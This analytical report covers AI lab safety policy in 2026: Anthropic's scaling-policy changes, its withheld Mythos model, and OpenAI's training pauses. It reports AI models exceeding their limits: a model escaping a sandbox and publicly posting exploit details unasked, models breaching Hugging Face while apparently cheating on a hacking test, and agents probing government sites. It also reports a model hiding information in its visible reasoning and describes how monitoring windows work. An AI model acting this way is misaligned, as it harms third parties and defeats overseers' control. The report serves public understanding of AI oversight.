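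Progress here counts as doubled if one year brings the growth of two normal years. In the company's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubled progress would therefore mean 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on other things, such as chips.

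Anthropic has made this test harder to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the pace of progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If human-led progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI kept the overall pace the same, that could have counted as a doubling under Version 3.1 but does not under Version 3.4.

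Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might continue without accelerating. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but in the steady case AI would already be responsible for half of all progress, and staff would depend on it for work they might no longer be able to check. Anthropic treats sabotage by a trusted model as a separate danger. It has promised to report on that danger but has not promised to delay because of it.

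The narrower test took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the assessment date in Anthropic's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models assessed was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

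On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count expected acceleration. Anthropic could have avoided the threshold by waiting for results from finished models, so the November decision counts against the suspicion that it narrowed the test in July to escape it.

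The decision also makes Appendix A a practical matter. Anthropic may not have a highly capable model yet, but it appears to expect one, and the clause for a company in the lead also covers a model that it "will imminently develop". Whether that clause applies depends largely on how close rivals are. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap. That makes it hard to claim clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model.

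### The clauses applied to an invented successor

Anthropic might finish a successor to its current models that crosses the threshold for automated AI research before the company can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

Suppose Anthropic is clearly six months ahead. It must delay development and deployment while it works on its safety argument. If it succeeds after three months, it can continue with half of its lead intact. If it fails, its rivals keep catching up until Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. The duty to delay then ends, even though the model is no safer. If Anthropic stands still while its rivals keep up their pace, a lead of *L* months can require a delay of at most *L* − *s* months, where *s* is the smallest lead Anthropic considers significant. If *s* is two months, a six-month lead can require at most four months of delay. Anthropic has never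 given a figure for *s*.

If Anthropic's lead is one month, a competitor will soon have a similar model, so the duty of a company in the lead does not apply. Anthropic's obligations then depend on how careful its competitors are. If every close competitor can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic must match their protections before continuing. This delay does not end when the lead runs out, so it could last far longer than a month. That means a small lead over careful rivals can constrain Anthropic more than a large lead over any rivals.

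If one of those rivals is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, even if the others are careful, because the clause requires strong evidence about all of them. How close the careless lab is also matters. If it is six months behind, Anthropic has to decide whether that lab will "soon" have a highly capable model, and the policy doesn't define "soon". If Anthropic had a six-month lead over everyone, it would have to delay even if all of its rivals were careless, but only until they got close.

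The clauses therefore work best when a lab is far ahead or its rivals are responsible. They give the least protection in a close race against a reckless lab, which is when safeguards are most likely to be weakened.

Anthropic can still stop in such a race, and it has said so since version 3.1. In April 2026, it explained that it could pause development whenever it considered this appropriate, and that this had already been true under version 3.0. Version 3.4 adds that the company "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer, even where Appendix A does not require one. This is a statement of intent rather than a commitment, since any company is free to stop making something. Amodei went slightly further in November, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

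Anthropic has made some use of this freedom by delaying the next model's training. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and Constantin reported that no safety or security incident had caused it. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. It alone will judge the results, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

### Proceeding because rivals would anyway

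When Anthropic has no duty to delay, it may still conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry. If it then goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is low, it has to put the argument in a Risk Report, the public assessment that it issues every three to six months. The report must contain four things beyond the usual analysis of the risks:

- how the abilities and safeguards of Anthropic's current and future models compare with those of its competitors, as far as it knows;
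- how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, it sees in keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. In the hypothetical race against a careless lab, Anthropic would have to say openly that the successor was dangerous, explain why it was continuing anyway, and persuade both bodies.

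The best part of the new arrangement is Anthropic's promise to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. Without such a promise, a lab that reasons from marginal risk could easily end up saying that its model is safe when it means only that other models are just as risky. In the earlier example, lab A would have to publish the 4 percent as well as the 1 point.

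The approval is a limited barrier. It applies to the Risk Report, which Anthropic does not issue with each new model, so the company could release a model weeks or months before the Board and the Trust voted on the reasoning. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy does not clearly extend the approval requirement to that analysis. Anthropic's leaders would also decide whether marginal risk had played a major or minor role.

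The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) also has doubts about the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he reads the company's prospectus as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Trust could refuse to approve a Risk Report, but the Board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy itself.

If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer has 30 days from receiving the report to comment, and can criticise Anthropic's decision but cannot block it.

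### OpenAI's adjustment clause

When OpenAI published its current *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

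Under this clause, OpenAI must meet an absolute standard of risk until a rival does something specific, and even then it can relax the standard only within limits. Anthropic, by contrast, promises to stop only if its competitors are far behind or demonstrably careful. On paper, OpenAI's rule is stricter, and it covers biological weapons and hacking as well as AI research.

OpenAI's clause could still lower standards step by step. If a rival releases a model with very weak safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own until they are only slightly better. A third lab with the same clause could then adopt safeguards somewhere between the two, without either lab breaking its commitment. The condition about overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met, and once a dangerous model is freely available, almost any further release will seem to add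 little risk.

The clause appears to still be in place and should apply until OpenAI replaces the *Preparedness Framework* with its planned rewrite. The rewrite will show whether OpenAI wants to keep the clause after a year in which the company voluntarily halted training.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, and Mowshowitz both accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. A commitment to stop is useful only when stopping would put a lab at a disadvantage, and competition creates that disadvantage. Anthropic already had plenty of competitors when it made the promise in September 2023, so it can hardly claim to be surprised by them. If it can drop the commitment when stopping would mean falling behind rivals, the commitment never restrained it in the cases that mattered.

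Some researchers joined Anthropic, and some critics held back, because the company had said it would stop if it couldn't make its models safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that policies of this kind also became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If lawmakers used such policies as evidence of what a responsible company could accept, Anthropic weakened that evidence when it weakened the best-known policy.

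Mowshowitz doesn't regard Anthropic as uniquely bad. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he credits it with bold stands, some at substantial sacrifice, and acknowledges that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. In his harsher reading of the prospectus in October, he concluded that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own and that its central business plan was to have AI improve AI. The company did slow down on its own a month later, so he was at least partly wrong about the first point.

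Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended the rewrite. The best argument for it is that rigid promises can distort the judgment of the people who apply them. If following the old policy to the letter might mean dropping out of the race for little benefit, staff will be tempted to find that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, or that a safeguard barely meets the standard. Anthropic would then keep the promise in form while its risk assessments became less honest. On this view, it is better for the company to say openly what it will and won't do before a particular model is at stake.

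On this view, the old policy was useful mainly because it made Anthropic get its safeguards ready in time, and the company can keep that benefit without threatening to stop. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists ambitious goals, and grades its own progress toward them. The goals are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will try not to lower one just because it has missed it.

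Critics can answer that the old deadlines worked because missing one meant holding back a product, whereas missing a Roadmap goal means some embarrassment. The early record doesn't settle this. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals, but these were to launch some security research projects and to write an internal report, neither of which would have been hard to do without outside pressure.

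Karnofsky's side is more convincing about honesty. A promise that the company no longer intended to keep would have misled everyone who relied on it, and Anthropic announced the change openly, months before it said it had met the threshold. But the complaint is mainly about the change itself, which being open about it doesn't answer. Anthropic could have kept a narrower unconditional promise, for instance to halt any training run whose weights it could not protect from ordinary criminals, which would have put it at little disadvantage in the race. It could also have extended the duties in Appendix A to biological weapons and hacking. Because it dropped one commitment when the competition grew, it will also find it harder to convince rivals that it would keep a joint agreement to stop.

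## Finished models kept from the public

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to stop, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Anthropic's new rules would have let it sell the model. Its previous best, Claude Opus 4.6, was two months old. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had never before published a system card, the long technical report that accompanies a new model, without also putting the model on sale.

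Staff already knew the model well by then, because Anthropic had made an early version widely available inside the company on 24 February, the day its rewritten policy took effect.

### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker might be able to use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. Opus 4.6 was much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried about Mythos Preview mainly because it could turn vulnerabilities into exploits and combine these into a complete attack.

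| Test | What the model had to do | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a general description, with one try at each | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes in a benchmark of 250 attempts |
| OSS-Fuzz | Crash about 1,000 open-source projects, with one run at each of some 7,000 entry points | One crash at tier 3 of 5, none higher | Ten crashes at tier 5, complete control of the program |

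The two models' scores are fairly close on CyberGym, which mostly tests finding a flaw, but far apart on the Firefox test, which starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. Anthropic sorted these crashes into 50 groups and gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each. To succeed, the model had to pick a usable flaw and build a program that read a secret and copied it elsewhere. It gained partial control in 29 further attempts, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

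The test was easier than attacking a real user because Anthropic had left out the browser's sandbox, which walls off web pages from the rest of the computer, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in Firefox 148. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. But Mythos Preview still did better than Opus 4.6 when Anthropic removed those two, and it could exploit four flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one.

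Carlini and colleagues found thousands of unknown flaws in software that people were using, and the model rated these flaws high or critical in severity. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating in 89 percent of them. One flaw had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand-run search that found it cost less than $20,000 and also turned up several dozen other problems. Attackers would not have needed much skill either, since Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

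Outside testers found that the model could complete an attack on a simulated corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the simulation lacked many of the defences that real networks have. The model failed against a simulated industrial system and couldn't find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current patches.

### A decision outside the policy

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's duties to delay applied only to a model that could automate AI research, and Anthropic judged, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview could not. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe as low, and thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

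Anthropic waited to give defenders time. Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, programs that feed random input into software to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security researchers had feared, but they are now a basic tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run too, but think attackers could benefit first if labs release such models carelessly.

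No rule required the hold, so it is good evidence that Anthropic would give up some sales over a danger it took seriously. It is weaker evidence of what the company will do next time. The policy set no conditions for ending the hold, and nobody outside the company had to approve ending it, so Anthropic could have released the model a week later without breaking any promise.

### Who got access

Anthropic released the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven launch partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software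 also got access.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text by which labs measure use. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because testing a system's defences often means attacking it.

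On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet the company's security requirements first.

### How the hold ended

In April, Anthropic said that a wider release of such models would have to wait for safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to launch the safeguards first on an upcoming Claude Opus model, which would be less dangerous if they failed. They were meant to block plainly malicious requests, such as building a computer worm, and most requests for exploits, even though exploits have some legitimate uses.

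On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards robust enough for general release. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users. Fable's high-risk requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. Everyone with access to Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5.

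Anthropic had spent more than a week building the safeguards. It later said that its own staff, two governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break them before the launch. Either it decided in the few days after 2 June that they were good enough, or it accepted less than it had described that day. It said it expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards for many kinds of request. It aimed to make these jailbreaks hard to find and to catch attackers quickly, partly by keeping customers' data for 30 days.

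The public hold therefore lasted nine weeks, or 15 counting from the start of wide internal use. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, and its successors are still partly restricted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same division in September, with Fable 5.1 open to all and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners.

Defenders benefited considerably from those weeks. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic reported in an update on the project that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

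But finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed, and fixing was slow. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. In June, Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. Its disclosure rules let it keep a flaw's details secret for up to 135 days after reporting it, more than twice the length of the hold. Many of the flaws were probably still open when Fable 5 launched, so anyone who hadn't patched had to rely on the model's safeguards.

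Anthropic's lead was short. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI may have had one by 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That day, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and limited access at the US government's request. This estimate is based on how officials reacted, because the two models have not been compared on the same tests. Anthropic had released Fable 5 more than two weeks before OpenAI's preview, so it did not wait for a rival's launch to make the hold pointless.

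### Three other holds

The public has had to wait for finished models in other cases, but for different reasons.

| Model | Who decided | Basis | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI | General caution | About nine months, in stages | OpenAI published the full model |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Anthropic | Measured hacking ability | Nine weeks | Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards |
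| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | US Commerce Department | Export control law | 18 days | Commerce lifted the controls |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Voluntary agreement | 13 days | OpenAI released it generally |

GPT-2 was an early language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version in February 2019, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, considers GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the caution was reasonable, because OpenAI did not know what the model could do. Anthropic, by contrast, already had working exploits. OpenAI was also publishing the weights, which it could never take back, whereas Anthropic would have offered an online service that it could shut off.

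The US government became involved on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary process leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

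Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

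The legal basis was export control law, not the executive order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter, the powers to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and to inform a particular company that it needs a licence. Just Security explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

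An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that these export rules fit an AI service badly. Customers receive a model's answers, not the model itself, yet Commerce required a licence for the models. Officials may have been concerned about answers the models might give in future, but Commerce's own export bureau has said that potential access does not count as a release.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that found only a few minor, known flaws, which it said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. It argued that recalling a model over such a narrow problem would halt new releases at every frontier lab. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent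 process set out in law.

In April, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because the model could do things that other models could not. By June, it was defending Fable 5, a model of the same class, partly on the ground that its marginal risk was small. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards made the risks from Fable 5 comparable to those of models already in use across the industry.

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

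In a milder case, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and began with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. But it also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, the German broadcaster DW reported.

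OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied having approved the release, saying that no approval was needed and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". That seemed inconsistent with what had happened to Anthropic a month earlier. Axios also overstated the executive order's scope by describing it as barring mandatory licensing. The order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement, which leaves other laws, including export controls, unchanged.

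These two episodes show that a government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, without a new law, while a rival's products stay on sale. They reveal little about when a lab would stop voluntarily, because Anthropic fought the order and OpenAI agreed to a brief limit while objecting to the practice.

### The charge of marketing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", according to Machine Herald (2026), which cited TechCrunch. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising the product's power, and in April outsiders could check very few of Anthropic's findings because almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some undisclosed findings so that it could later prove it already had them, but the fingerprints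 did not help anyone assess the findings at the time.

Mozilla's results are the best reply to Altman's criticism, since the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* that a single such bug would have been an emergency in 2025. Altman's company, OpenAI, also weakened his criticism days after he made it by launching GPT-5.5-Cyber, a less restricted version of its model, for vetted users only.

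Anthropic's actions during the hold also fit its stated concern about misuse. Before releasing the models to the public, it added filters and a weaker fallback model, and began keeping customers' data for 30 days. It said the data rule had real downsides with customers. Anthropic didn't necessarily invent the danger just because it made good publicity.

### An advantage for large firms

The programmer Simon Willison found Anthropic's worries credible but pointed out that the hold was bad news for anyone who was not a trusted partner. He also wanted OpenAI involved, noting that its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding vulnerabilities. Most of the launch partners were among the world's largest technology companies, which could afford good security anyway and could now start fixing their products while smaller competitors waited.

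Anthropic says it chose partners whose code many people depend on. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including small firms. For most of the organisations that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. If access has to be limited, this is a sensible way to decide who gets it.

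Most defenders still had no access. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had them after the June expansion. Patches to other companies' software did not protect a small company's own custom software. Fable 5 only partly solved the problem, because safeguards that stop attackers from building exploits also hinder defenders who need to test their systems. In October, Anthropic expanded a scheme that lets qualifying security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks.

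### Racing with a withheld model

The hold did not slow Anthropic's own research. When Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI, the typical answer was about four times. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress, which also depends on computing power, sped up by less than a factor of two. Several early reports that the model had made a major discovery on its own proved overstated, and in some cases it had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

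Anthropic had observed a roughly fourfold productivity gain and thought that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40-fold. A rough estimate of the actual speed-up assumes that multiplying productivity by *u* multiplies the pace of progress by *u*^*e*. If a 40-fold gain doubles the pace, *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain multiplies the pace by 4^0.19, or about 1.3. At that rate, the 15 weeks between the start of internal use and the release of Fable 5 would have produced as much progress as 19 or 20 weeks without AI.

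That is a gain of about a month, but not all of it came from the withheld model, because staff would otherwise have used Opus 4.6. Researchers at rival labs also had AI assistants. The survey relied on people's impressions of their own productivity, which are often wrong. Even so, a gain of two or three weeks would matter in a race where Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay.

Anthropic also limited how much its public model, Fable 5, could help others build highly capable AI. At launch, the model gave worse answers to some requests about this work without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the model so that it either refuses openly or hands the request to a weaker model and tells the user. There is a safety case for such a limit, but it gives outside researchers less help from the model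 than Anthropic's own staff can get.

Anthropic never claimed to be pausing. It wrote that it would study Mythos Preview while developing the next generation of models for general use, and it released two new models nine weeks later. Internal use also had some safety benefits, because Anthropic's own researchers found the first thousands of flaws and learned what the safeguards had to stop. Someone who mainly fears criminals with hacking tools can reasonably see the hold as a success, but it changed very little about the race and may have helped Anthropic pull ahead.

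Keeping the model inside the company did not fully contain it either. In one test, Anthropic told an early version to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model escaped, gained broad access to the internet and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites.

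## OpenAI's training pause and cancelled release in 2026

Anthropic kept training new models while it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Between the two halts it launched GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for hacking. On 28 September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The breach at Hugging Face

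In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards so that refusals would not hide what they could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and data. OpenAI had not told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other unnamed services.

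The models were working on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym and were probably trying to cheat. OpenAI later used the hardest of these problems to check whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task.

Before the breach, OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not watch every run in which a model used tools. It later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI controlled the models less tightly inside the company than in its public products.

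Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again in a more limited form, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

### The August pause

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the breach. The company announced its conclusion the next day and paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

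A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing progress on one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The Associated Press dates this pause to July, and OpenAI's disclosure described it in the past tense, although it is usually called the August pause. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the disclosure.

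| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models executing code or using internet tools in research clusters | Immediately after the July breach | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | After the breach | After two weeks |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | 7 August | As each piece of work met the controls |
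| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Date unclear | Still on hold on 1 September |

The pause was unilateral but only partial. Smaller-scale training and testing continued, as did any Astra work that met the new controls. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first, which temporarily favoured it over other research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported a shift of resources towards safety.

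OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, was not pausing. Days earlier, it had said in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

### What the pause cost

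OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure for the monitoring but no total.

OpenAI's monitoring system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole course of the task. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model that can break into a browser might therefore have about an hour to act before anyone stopped it.

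OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes extra compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors (the computing power that runs the models). If the monitored work occupied 1,000 chips, monitoring it would take about 200 more. The increase in OpenAI's total compute use is less than 20 percent, because the estimate covers only monitored work, but it lasts as long as the monitoring does.

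Computing power was scarce at the time. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of Astra. OpenAI cannot use the same chips to monitor models in the lab and serve those customers at the same time.

### The evidence OpenAI accepted

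On 18 August OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before it went ahead with the largest run. It restarted that run ten days later, saying it had put new safety and security requirements in place. The detailed results it published on 1 September were for Astra itself, but the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the results are only indirect evidence that the restart was safe.

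OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Because Astra's training data might have included some of those flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led test, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

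OpenAI then had to show that it could control such a model. It relied mainly on four kinds of evidence:

- **Refusals.** Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Temptation.** In simulated versions of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never did.
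- **Respect for restrictions.** Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra, with the power to stop a task automatically.

The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is large, and the temptation test addresses the failure that had just occurred. But the test can't show that the risk is negligible. If a model makes no attempts in 100 independent tests, its true rate of attempts could still be about 3 percent, and Astra would soon be doing an enormous number of tasks.

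A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it. The AI policy publication Transformer pointed out that, by OpenAI's own account, Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, much harder to monitor than earlier models, and able to manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. This weakens both the temptation results and the monitoring meant to catch what the tests miss, since that monitoring relies partly on the model's visible reasoning.

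OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first raised the possibility of Critical ability. It initially gave the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2026) that the government had tested the model under a standard process, but he declined to describe it.

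OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. But OpenAI declared the model Critical and its safeguards sufficient in the same post, so the formal finding didn't require a halt. OpenAI had imposed the restrictions that mattered during the previous 25 days, while it was unsure whether the model was Critical. Acting before it was certain was more cautious than waiting, but it also let OpenAI make the formal finding once it was ready to release the model.

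### A second halt in September

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press).

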